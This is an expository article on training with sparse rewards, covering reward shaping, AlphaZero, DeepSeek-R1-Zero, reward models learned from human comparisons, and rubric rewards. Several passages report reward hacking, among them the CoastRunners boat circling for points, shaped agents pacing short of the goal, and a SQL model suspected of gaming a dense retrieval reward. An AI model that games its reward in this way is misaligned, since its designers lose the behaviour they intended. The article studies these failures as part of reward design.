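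Another idea is to have the algorithm discover useful subgoals by itself. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* reports that methods designed for this failed to identify subgoals that had no reward of their own, and did no better than general-purpose methods. The distance between completing a subtask and collecting its reward also strongly affected how good the policy became.

Trainers can also waste less computation on unanimous groups. *DAPO* (2025) discards them and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed groups, which reached the same performance with less training. This relies on the model already solving enough of the questions some of the time. At a 0.5% success rate, finding one mixed group of eight takes about 25 groups, or 200 attempts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the filter biases training towards questions of medium difficulty, because it tends to remove very hard and very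 easy ones, and that this may limit the model's progress at the edge of its abilities. It instead samples more attempts for each hard question.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) makes a different objection, that filtering on hard questions teaches a model to avoid the wrong answers it has seen more than to repeat the rare right ones. A right answer to a hard question is almost always in a mixed group, so filtering hardly changes its average advantage. But at a 0.5% success rate, only about 3.4% of wrong answers share their group of eight with a right one. Filtering removes the rest, which makes the average negative advantage of a wrong answer about 29 times as large. This arithmetic is correct, but filtering doesn't alter the groups it keeps, and the advantages in each still add up to zero, so the averages alone don't show that the model learns more to avoid wrong answers than to repeat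 right ones.

When no attempt succeeds, a trainer can temporarily change the reward. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) did this for programming tasks that a model never solved, first rewarding the share of tests passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when the model still solved fewer than one task in 10,000, but those few complete solutions were enough for training to continue on the all-or-nothing reward. The method assumes that programs that pass more tests are closer to a complete solution, which may not be true if the easy tests only check special cases.

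### What guided AlphaZero and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from a reward given only at the end of each game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that it started from random play and overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew 72.

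Several other things made up for the rare reward. AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent was always about as good as it was. In Go, where one side must win, even two random players produce a success and a failure in every game. It also knew the rules exactly and could try out moves in simulation before choosing one. Its search favoured moves that it had rarely tried, that its network considered likely, or that led to positions with a high estimated value. Training then adjusted the network to reduce this error:

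(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the reward for the final result, v is the value the network predicted for the position, π is the share of the search devoted to each move, and p is the network's own probability for each move. The first term trains the value estimate on the game's result. The second trains p to match π, so the search turns a sparse reward into detailed feedback on every move. The last term discourages large parameters.

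Most tasks outside board games lack an exact simulator and an evenly matched opponent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of DeepSeek's model trained without demonstrations of reasoning, had neither. DeepSeek rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format, weighting the two equally. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question and trained the model for 10,400 steps. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

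The guidance came from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. The starting model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code and some answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this enabled it to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then select and improve. If the model answered a question correctly 15.6% of the time, 93% of groups of 16 answers would contain both right and wrong ones. A network that initially produced random text would almost never have produced a right answer.

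DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME, and the company recommended using large models. But *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists a 7-billion-parameter model, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, that started from a different base model and reached 56.4% on the same test. Small models can therefore also do well, and the starting model's knowledge and the details of training probably mattered as well as size.

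### How much freedom a sparse reward leaves

A reward that depends only on the result does not specify how the agent should achieve it. In an online discussion, one AI safety writer gave the example of a two-legged robot rewarded only for climbing a mountain 15 kilometres away. If training somehow succeeded, the robot might not walk at all, but instead exploit a flaw in the physics simulator that flings it across the map. Rewarding each foot placement would make training easier and the outcome more predictable, because far fewer behaviours would score well.

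The same writer argued that this freedom is mostly theoretical. A robot that moves at random will never reach the mountain, so training has nothing to reinforce. A computer of unlimited power could try every possible policy and pick the highest-scoring one, however strange, but real training needs guidance from demonstrations, intermediate rewards or a model of the world. On this view, how much freedom the guidance leaves is a much greater concern than whether a method counts as reinforcement learning.

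A researcher in the same discussion replied that guidance need not make a system predictable. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, learns its own model of a game and uses it to plan. It has enough structure to learn well, yet nobody could foresee its strategies by reading its code. The researcher added that someone who understood the brain's design could not have predicted nuclear weapons from it. The first writer agreed that a system could be both guided and surprising, but said that people can still know the limits of what it might do. For example, MuZero may find an unexpected chess move, but it will not do anything except play chess.

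But that limit comes from the chessboard, and it would be much weaker for an agent with internet access. AlphaZero supports the researcher's point, since its search was highly structured but nothing rewarded it for playing in a familiar style. Dense rewards also vary in how much they restrict the solution. A score for each footstep specifies how to walk, while Clay and colleagues' milestones could be reached by several methods. Their trained model found valid solutions that differed from the one they had used for priming.

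DeepSeek-R1-Zero often mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, which its reward for correct answers did not discourage. For the next version, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly worsened performance.

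## Adding intermediate rewards by hand

Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards so that a policy gets useful feedback before it first succeeds. Designers want these rewards to speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best, but the most obvious ones often do change it. Any added reward can reduce performance on the original task, as when DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and the model became slightly less accurate.

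### A bonus for every step right

In the five-cell corridor, suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for every step to the right, on top of the reward of 1 for entering cell 4. With a discount of 0.9, walking straight to the goal is now worth 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) + 0.729 = 2.45. Pacing between cells 0 and 1 forever earns the bonus on every other step, for a total of 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) = 2.63. Walking to cell 3 and then pacing between cells 3 and 2 is worth even more, at 3.08. The highest-scoring policy therefore gets within one step of the goal but never enters it, because entering would end the bonuses.

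A smaller bonus, below about 0.27, would work here because walking to the goal would still be the best plan. But that limit depends on the discount factor. At 0.99, later bonuses count for much more, and the limit falls to about 0.02. In a task too large to solve by hand, the designer can only guess the limit.

### Charging for retreat as well as paying for progress

The bonus fails because a step right earns something and the step back costs nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this in every environment. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

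F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount. To see the effect, add up the discounted bonuses over an attempt that passes through states s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. If the attempt never ends, the result is the same as long as the potentials are bounded, because γᵀ shrinks towards zero. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best.

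Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper, gives the same argument for individual actions. Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s. Shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s), which subtracts the same amount for every action in a state and so preserves their ranking by Q. This is true whatever policy the agent follows afterwards, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

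Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse, that any other kind of addition, apart from rescaling the reward, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A flat bonus may be harmless in a particular task, as the 0.2 bonus is in the corridor, but showing this requires knowledge of the task.

The potential of a final state must be zero because no later step can cancel what the agent gained by arriving there. Suppose the corridor has a second exit beside cell 0, which ends the attempt with no reward, and the designer gives that exit a potential of 1. Leaving through it at once earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, more than the 0.729 for walking to the goal. The same mistake can occur when a time limit cuts attempts short and the program treats the last state as final without setting its potential to zero.

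Now take the corridor again, with a potential of 0.5 times the cell number and zero at the goal:

| Move | Flat bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 3 to the goal | 0.5 | −1.50 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | −0.55 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | −0.60 |

Stepping from cell 0 to cell 1 and back earns 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, however often the agent repeats it. Walking to the goal earns 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.81 × 0.35 + 0.729 × (1 − 1.50) = 0.729, the same as without shaping. Entering the goal from cell 3 is still the better choice even though that step now scores −0.5 in total, because an agent that never enters the goal loses 1.5 in the long run.

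The discount in the formula also keeps the agent from gaining reward by moving back and forth. With a plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the agent would gain 0.5 for stepping right from cell 0 and lose 0.5 for stepping back one move later. That loss would be discounted to 0.45, so each round trip would give a net gain of 0.05.

Individual shaping rewards can still look wrong when the potentials are negative. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, an agent that keeps bumping into the wall in cell 0 earns 0.9 × (−4) + 4 = 0.4 at every step. Over an endless attempt, the discounted sum of these rewards is 4. A direct walk to the goal earns the same total from shaping, plus the true reward, which the agent at the wall never receives.

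### Choosing a potential

The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. In the corridor, its values are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells 0 to 3. With these potentials, every step right, including the last, earns a reward of exactly 0, and every step left earns between −0.07 and −0.19, so an agent that considers only its next reward would go straight to the goal.

In practice, designers estimate the value function, since they would have no need to train an agent if they already knew it. One of Klassen's examples is a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The distance to the goal divided by 0.8 is a reasonable estimate of the number of steps left, and the potential is minus that number. In a harder version, the agent must collect four numbered flags in order before going to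 the goal. Distance to the goal is misleading there, since the next flag may lie in the opposite direction. The potential is instead calculated as if the task had five stages of equal length and the agent were halfway through the current one. With n stages complete and an estimate of t steps for the whole task, it is −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5. If t is 40, collecting a flag raises the potential by 8.

The state has to include the number of flags the agent holds, for the same reason that the two-room task needed a memory of the first button. Without that number, a designer could not define this potential.

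### The bicycle, the footballer and the boat

Researchers ran into the corridor problem before Ng and his co-authors explained it. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they say that at first they rewarded the agent for heading towards the goal but didn't penalise it for heading away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Each lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius takes the bicycle about 40 metres closer to a distant goal and then 40 metres further away, and only the approach affected the agent's reward.

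Klassen reduces this to a short line of states in which each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step toward the goal gives a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then give a net reward of 1. Without a discount, enough of these round trips will outweigh any reward for reaching the goal. If the step back also subtracts 3, the round trip gives −2, the same as without the bonus.

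A robot footballer can go wrong in a similar way. In a teaching example from Brown University (2024), the designer adds a reward for getting the ball to the natural reward for scoring goals, and the accumulated reward for touching the ball outweighs the reward for scoring. If a goal is worth 10 and a touch 0.1, a robot that taps the ball five times a second earns as much in 20 seconds as it would from a goal. A potential for having the ball would add reward when the robot gains possession and subtract it when the robot loses possession, so tapping would earn nothing.

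The third well-known case is a slightly different mistake, though it is often described as the same one. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

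DeepMind (2020) presents the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. In OpenAI's account, though, the targets were part of the game's own scoring system, not something added to help with training. The game did not directly reward progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The boat is therefore an example of a bad proxy. Adding potential-based shaping to the game's score would have preserved the circling in the lagoon, because Ng and his co-authors proved that such shaping does not change which policy is best under the original reward.

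### What the theorem leaves open

Even when shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, the learner may never find it. Suppose a designer gets the direction of the corridor wrong and sets the potential to −0.5 times the cell number. Stepping right from cell 0 now scores −0.45, and bumping into the wall scores 0. A learner that starts with every estimate at zero and always picks the action with the highest estimate will step right from cell 0 at most once, because doing so lowers its estimate for that move. It then bumps into the wall for ever, even though going to the goal is still the best policy under this reward.

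*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains why a poor potential does this. The proof covers Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action and corrects it after each move. It compares two learners that have the same experiences. One receives the shaping rewards, while the other receives none but starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s). Both make the same corrections throughout training.

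The first move in the corridor, with the sensible potential, shows how. The shaped learner goes from cell 0 to cell 1 and receives 0.45, so its estimate of zero was 0.45 too low. The other learner receives nothing, but its estimate for cell 1 is already 0.5, and 0.9 × 0.5 is also 0.45. The two also choose their actions with the same probabilities if the choice depends only on the differences between estimates, as it does in the usual methods.

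In Q-learning, then, potential-based shaping is a way of giving the learner initial value estimates, which can speed up or slow down learning depending on how good they are. Wiewiora points out that initial estimates below the true values can make the time to find a goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, while overestimates keep it polynomial when moves have predictable results. For a small table of states, setting the initial estimates directly is simpler than shaping. Shaping remains useful for neural networks because it is hard to set their initial estimates before training.

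Wiewiora's result does not cover the group comparisons that dominate language-model training, where potential-based shaping can have no effect at all. Suppose trainers add potential-based rewards at every token, with a discount of 1, and give each response a single advantage based on its total reward. All the responses in a group start from the same prompt, so the shaping changes every total by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and subtracting the group's mean removes it.

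Potential-based shaping can help only if the algorithm credits each token with the rewards that come after it. The shaping rewards then add −Φ at that point in the text to the token's credit, which may reduce the noise in the update without changing its average. If an intermediate reward affects training by changing the total reward for a response, it changes what the policy is trained to do, which can be worth doing, but the theorem no longer applies.

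### Potentials that depend on what the learner has seen

An exploration bonus depends on the learner's history, so an ordinary potential, which depends only on the current state, can't express it. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) extends the theorem by treating learning itself as the task. It models this task as a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which the state includes everything the learner has observed so far. A potential on this larger state can reward gaining useful knowledge as well as reaching a useful position.

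They prove that in meta-learning, where training produces a learning algorithm instead of a policy for one task, a bonus is guaranteed to leave the best learning algorithm unchanged if and only if it is potential-based on the larger state. For ordinary training, they prove that if the potential never falls and has an upper limit, then after enough training the policy that scores best with the bonus is arbitrarily close to the true best. This is because the potential eventually has almost no room left to rise.

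One test has 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried, which can't exceed 100. With a bonus based on this potential, the agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus, and it still settled on the right one. A more common bonus, which rewards the agent for varying its recent choices, made it keep switching between the right lever and useless ones.

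Lidayan and colleagues also tried three bonuses in Mountain Car, where the car has to back up one slope before it can climb the other. A raw bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley got the car further up the slopes early in training, but the final policy avoided the goal to keep collecting the bonus. When they used the same distance as an ordinary potential, the car learned to reach the goal, but no faster than with no bonus. They suggest that this is because the car has to roll down to reach the goal, and each time it does, it loses the bonus it gained on the way up. The third bonus used the furthest distance the car had reached at any point in training, smoothed to limit the effect of a single lucky attempt. Rolling back then brought no extra penalty, and the car learned to reach the goal sooner.

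This example clearly shows the difference between a safe bonus and a useful one. But the problem is small, and the designers already understood its solution, so they knew that height on either slope was useful. Someone with an unfamiliar task may not know what to reward.

Many current methods change the bonus during training, for example as value estimates improve. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of such methods. The established guarantee covers fixed potentials. Bahrpeyma considers it an open question how the speed at which a reward adapts relates to the learner's stability.

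### Two recent comparisons

Language-model trainers often add intermediate rewards that are not potential-based, and recent results are mixed on whether they help. In *ACE-SQL*, Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026) trained a model that turns questions into database queries in two stages. In the retrieval stage, it picks the database columns it needs, and in the generation stage, it writes a query using only those columns. The same network handles both stages, and a program checks whether the final query returns the right result.

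They tried two rewards for retrieval. The sparse reward gives credit only when the chosen columns exactly match the set used most often in the model's own successful queries. The dense reward gives partial credit for covering any set that has worked before, and subtracts half the share of chosen columns that appear in none of those sets. The table gives accuracy on 1,534 test questions. To score retrieval separately, they passed the chosen columns to a different model, which wrote the queries.

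| Training | Retrieval | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 61.5% | 63.6% |
| Sparse retrieval reward | 64.2% | 65.3% |
| Dense retrieval reward | 62.3% | 62.1% |

The dense reward improved retrieval by 0.8 points, compared with 2.7 for the sparse reward, and left the full system 1.5 points worse than before training. One possible reason is that the formula gives partial credit for incomplete sets of columns. If a query needs four columns and the model picks three, it scores 0.75, although no correct query is possible without the fourth. The model can also take every column from several working sets and still get the full score, because the penalty applies only to columns that have never been useful. Chen and colleagues suspect this kind of reward hacking. They also found that the dense reward unbalanced training, making updates for retrieval about twice as large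 as those for query writing for much of the run.

The conditions here favored the sparse reward. Earlier training had taught the model both jobs, and each training question had 2 to 14 successes in 16 trial queries, so groups in which every query succeeded or every query failed would have been fairly rare. The differences are also small, since 1.5 points is 23 questions. The result is evidence against this formula for partial credit, but weaker evidence against dense rewards in general.

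Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, report the opposite result on one task. Their agent, a four-billion-parameter medical language model, sees an incomplete, simulated patient case. It can ask about one finding at a time, at a cost of 0.03 per question, before committing to an action. The outcome reward is the usefulness of that action minus the cost of the questions. The dense version adds credit for each answer that reduces uncertainty about the patient's hidden condition:

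λ × (uncertainty before the answer − uncertainty after it)

Uncertainty here means the entropy of the simulator's probabilities, which is zero when one condition has probability 1 and highest when all conditions are equally likely. The number λ sets how large the credit is.

These credits also telescope, and their total is λ times the drop in uncertainty from start to end. They amount to a potential-based bonus without the final step, which would cancel the remaining potential when the agent commits. The credits therefore change the objective by rewarding the agent for being well informed when it commits. If the final step had been included, the training method would have cancelled the whole bonus. Murphy and Saenz say that potential-based shaping inspired the credits, but they do not claim that the credits leave the best policy unchanged.

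Every trained agent was scored on the outcome reward alone. In the diagnosis task, agents trained with the credit averaged 0.313 over three training runs, and agents trained without it averaged 0.285. The gap is slightly less than the penalty for asking one question, and the ranges across runs overlap. The improvement was clearer on moderately serious cases, where the share of cases with at least one of 12 attempts close to the best possible score rose from 38% to 67%. Only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk, too few to show whether the credit made the agent safer.

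On the other two tasks, the credit slightly lowered the overall score. For repeat prescriptions it was 0.415 with the credit and 0.431 without. In the third task, which was adjusting the dose of a blood thinner, Murphy and Saenz also varied the strength of the credit:

| Strength of credit (λ) | Questions per case | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (outcome reward only) | 1.40 | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 1.24 | −0.010 |
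| 0.1 | 2.67 | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 4.10 | −0.091 |

Under the best possible policy, the agent asks about 2.8 questions per case. A useful question reduces uncertainty by about 0.33, so its bonus exceeds the penalty for asking once λ is above roughly 0.09. Below that, the agent asked too few questions. At 0.2, the bonus for a useful question exceeds the penalty even if the answer could not change the treatment, and the agent asked too many. At 0.1, it asked about the right number but still scored lower than it did without the bonus. A bonus can easily correct the number of questions, but the agent must also ask the right ones and use the answers well. Each value of λ was tested in a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

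Both studies used an intermediate reward that changed the objective, so it mattered whether a partial result was useful on its own. Having only three of the four necessary columns is nearly useless to the query writer, but knowing more about a patient usually helps, until the burden of further questions outweighs their benefit. The usefulness of partial results also matters when a learned model scores the steps.

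### Rewards written by language models

Designers can also have a language model write the reward. *Eureka* (2023) used GPT-4 to write reward functions as computer code for simulated robots. The system trains policies on the candidate rewards, gives the model the training results, and asks it to improve the code. To choose between candidates, the system needs a measure of success at the task, which can be sparse. In effect, the search turns a check on the final result into a dense reward, but it requires many training runs. For example, five rounds of 16 candidates would take 80 runs.

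The resulting rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in the Isaac set of robot problems and on 15 of 20 tasks in the Dexterity set. Rewards written by the weaker GPT-3.5 did worse but still matched or beat the human ones on most of the Isaac tasks. Today's models write much better code than GPT-4 did, so these figures probably understate what the method can now achieve.

Most of the rewards that *Eureka* produced correlated only weakly with the human ones, and some that performed better were counterintuitive. Such rewards can improve performance, but they make the code harder to review because an unfamiliar term might be a real improvement or a loophole. Selecting rewards by task score helps only to the extent that the score measures what the designers want. If the score were points in CoastRunners, the search would favour whichever reward made the boat circle fastest.

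Designers could limit the risk by asking the model for a potential instead of a reward and having fixed code compute the difference in potential. A mistake by the model could then slow learning but could not change which policy is best. However, the model could no longer correct a task score that was wrong to begin with. Bahrpeyma counts shaping driven by large pretrained models as one of the twelve families of adaptive methods. The guarantee for fixed potentials does not apply if the model rewrites the reward while a policy is still training on it.

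## Learning a reward model from judgements

*Eureka* could search for better reward code because a program could measure success at each task. No program can measure whether an explanation is clear or a backflip looks right, but most people can tell, so designers can train a reward model on their judgements.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, took this idea from small problems to deep neural networks. Most later methods follow some version of their procedure:

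1. Run the current policy and record samples of its behaviour.
2. Show people pairs of samples and ask which is better, or ask for a rating of each.
3. Train a reward model to give higher scores to the samples people preferred.
4. Train the policy on the reward model's scores.
5. Collect judgements of the new behaviour, update the reward model and continue.

The reward model reduces the human time needed for training. In these experiments, people judged less than 1% of the agents' experience, and the model scored the rest.

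Step 5 matters because training changes what the policy does, so judgements of its early attempts may not cover its later ones. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the results were poor. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same long rally.

In the same experiments, people found it much easier to compare two samples consistently than to give each a consistent score. On simulated robots, a reward model trained on comparisons also worked much better than one trained on the exact true scores, probably because those scores varied so much in size.

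### Turning comparisons into scores

The usual way to fit scores to comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives samples A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The model predicts an even split when two samples have equal scores, and a 73% chance that the judge will choose the higher-scoring sample when the scores differ by 1. The loss for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the judge's choice.

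| Score of the chosen sample minus the other | Predicted chance of that choice (P) | Loss (−ln P) | Push on the gap (1 − P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column shows how strongly one comparison pushes the two scores apart. The push is stronger when the model gave the judge's choice a lower probability. If judges prefer A to B 73% of the time, training settles on a gap of 1, where the average loss is 0.58. A gap of 2 would reduce the loss when judges choose A but increase it when they choose B, raising the average to 0.66.

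Only the difference between scores affects the prediction, so scores of 1 and 0 fit the data as well as scores of 101 and 100. With language models, judges usually compare responses to the same prompt, so a different constant could be added to each prompt's scores without changing the fit. A response that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. Group comparisons avoid this problem because subtracting the group's mean score removes the constant.

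The constant can do harm when a model scores every step and attempts vary in length. In the five-cell corridor, adding 1 to the reward for every move raises the return for walking straight to the goal from 0.73 to 4.17, but pacing up and down for ever then earns 10. Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards so that they averaged zero. They also removed early endings from their tasks, because stopping an attempt when the robot falls over reveals part of the goal. This change also made all attempts equally long.

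A score gap measures how reliably judges prefer one response, which may differ from how much better it is. The gap can be large when every judge notices a small spelling mistake, and it can even favour the worse response when only one judge in four notices a dangerous error. Some trainers ask judges how strong their preference is and require a larger gap when it is stronger. Lambert's textbook chapter *Reward Modeling* reports that Meta used such a margin for Llama 2 and dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk.

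The model also assumes that preferences fit on a single scale. If judges choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the rewards in each pair differ by about 1. A's reward is then about 2 higher than C's, so the model must predict that judges will choose A over C 88% of the time. It cannot represent judges who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip

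In the 2017 experiments, people compared clips one or two seconds long. They could prefer either clip, call the two equal, or say they could not compare them, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. The reward model gave a number to every step, and the sum over a clip was the clip's score in the Bradley-Terry formula. Nobody labelled individual steps, but similar steps appeared in many clips, so the model could learn which steps made a clip better and provide a dense reward from occasional judgements.

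The researchers made two changes to the basic method to deal with unreliable data. First, they trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons, averaged their scores, and asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This selection helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Second, they assumed that 10% of answers were random. For a mistaken answer on a pair with a score gap of 10, this assumption reduces the loss from 10 to about 3, so a single mistake distorts the scores less.

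"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested its method on standard tasks by hiding the true reward from the agent and using it only to measure the result. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Atari games needed thousands of comparisons, and the results varied. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

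A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. The task had no true reward to hide from the robot, so they judged the result by watching it. For the Atari experiments, which used paid contractors, they estimated that 5,000 comparisons would take five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

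Human judgements sometimes worked better than the true reward. In the racing game *Enduro*, an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so the game's score gives it little to learn from. The judges preferred clips in which the agent came closer to overtaking, which amounted to reward shaping. They were partly judging what a clip might lead to, which is closer to value than to reward. This helps unless the agent can earn reward for progress without finishing the task, as the policy did on the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

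### From short clips to whole responses

With language models, people compare complete responses to the same prompt. Developers usually build the reward model from a trained language model, replacing the part that predicts the next token with a small layer that outputs one number at the end of the response. The reward is therefore sparse, whereas the 2017 reward model this method derives from scored every step.

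Ranking several responses at once yields more comparisons. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, people ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and mixing them freely into the training data made the reward model overfit. Lambert explains that OpenAI instead kept all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged their losses, so that each prompt counted once. Trainers also usually make only one pass through the comparisons to avoid overfitting.

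The reward model also now usually stays fixed during training, so new judgements arrive between rounds, if at all. This is simpler, but the Pong agents went wrong under the same condition.

### The forms now in use

The single-number model now has several alternatives, which differ in what someone has to label and in how often the policy gets a reward.

| Form | What gets a label | Main cost | Dense or sparse? |
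|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | Pairs of responses, or single responses with ratings | Human judgements in advance; each score is then cheap | Sparse: one score per response |
| Language-model judge | Nothing new; the designer writes instructions | Generating text for every score | Usually sparse |
| Written rubric | Each item, by a judge or a program, as met or not met | Writing a rubric for each prompt, then checking every item | Sparse, but with many possible values |
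| Robot success model | Whole videos, with a score for the outcome | Collecting failures as well as successes | Sparse: one score per attempt |
| Robot progress model | Stages reached, or frames of a video | A simulator that reports the stages, or a very large set of videos | Dense |

A language-model judge reads a response, or a pair of them, and writes an assessment, and a program extracts the score from it. This needs no new human labels, although the judge was trained on human text and often on human preferences. A designer can change the judge's standard by editing its instructions, whereas changing the standard of a scalar reward model would require new data.

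Sources disagree about whether judges or dedicated reward models are more accurate. Lambert writes that judges tend to score lower on tests of reward models. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), finds that models which write out an assessment typically do better than scalar ones built on the same language model. The survey covers reasoning tasks, mostly mathematics and code, where working through a solution helps to find mistakes. There may be less to work out in matters of taste. The survey also finds that a judge's accuracy rises with its reasoning ability, so judges have probably gained more than scalar models from recent progress. Judges remain slower because they may have to write hundreds of tokens to produce one number.

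### Rubrics

A rubric divides the judgement into items that a judge can check one at a time. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific question, working from a reference answer. Each item has a weight w and a verdict c, which is 1 if the response meets the item and 0 if it does not:

reward = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

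Essential items had a weight of 1, important items 0.7 and optional items 0.3, while avoiding a common pitfall had a weight of 0.9. In a rubric with one item of each kind, a response that misses only the optional item scores 2.6/2.9 = 0.90. A response that misses only the essential item still scores 1.9/2.9 = 0.66, so easier items can make up for most of the loss.

The items all count towards a single reward at the end, like the milestones in Clay and colleagues' maths problem. This helps because responses that would get the same pass-or-fail score can get different rewards.

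In the version that performed best, a judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10, which replaced the weighted sum. A model trained this way scored 35.9% on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a test of medical advice, compared with 23.9% for a model trained on ratings from a judge without a rubric. Much of that gain may come from the reference answers, because a judge that saw the reference answer but no rubric produced a model that scored 31.7%. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%, so the automatic ones did no worse. HealthBench grades responses with rubrics, which favours models trained on them, but Gunjal and colleagues also found smaller gains on multiple-choice science questions.

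Checking every item is expensive. In a recent experiment, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, sampled eight responses to each of 32 prompts at every training step. With ten items per rubric, that would take 2,560 verdicts per step. They reduced the number with a method from educational testing, which treats each item as an exam question:

P(response meets the item) = Φ(a(z − b))

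Here z is the quality of the response, b is the difficulty of the item, and a is how sharply the item separates good responses from poor ones. The function Φ turns any number into a probability, with Φ(0) = 0.5. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the item. The reward is the value of z that best fits both the verdicts and a prior assumption that most responses are near average. An item that every response meets barely helps to identify the best one, so the judge can skip it.

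When only half the rubric items were judged, the share of items met by the model trained with the new method was within 0.1 percentage points of that met by a model trained on the full weighted sum, averaged over four datasets. When every item was judged, the new method was 1.7 points ahead. Yazdani and colleagues ran each training condition only once, so the evidence that the method needs fewer verdicts is stronger than the evidence for its small lead. The method also assumes that all the items reflect one underlying quality, which is doubtful for a rubric that asks for both completeness and brevity.

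Some rubric items do not need a judge's opinion. For questions about images, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract a value from the response, such as a time or a position, and a program to compare it with the right answer. The language model was not given the right answer, so it could not copy it. A judge handled only the items that no program could check, and failing an essential item set the whole reward to zero. The average score on 15 tests rose by 4.7 points over the untrained model. The gain over training with final-answer checks alone was 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data.

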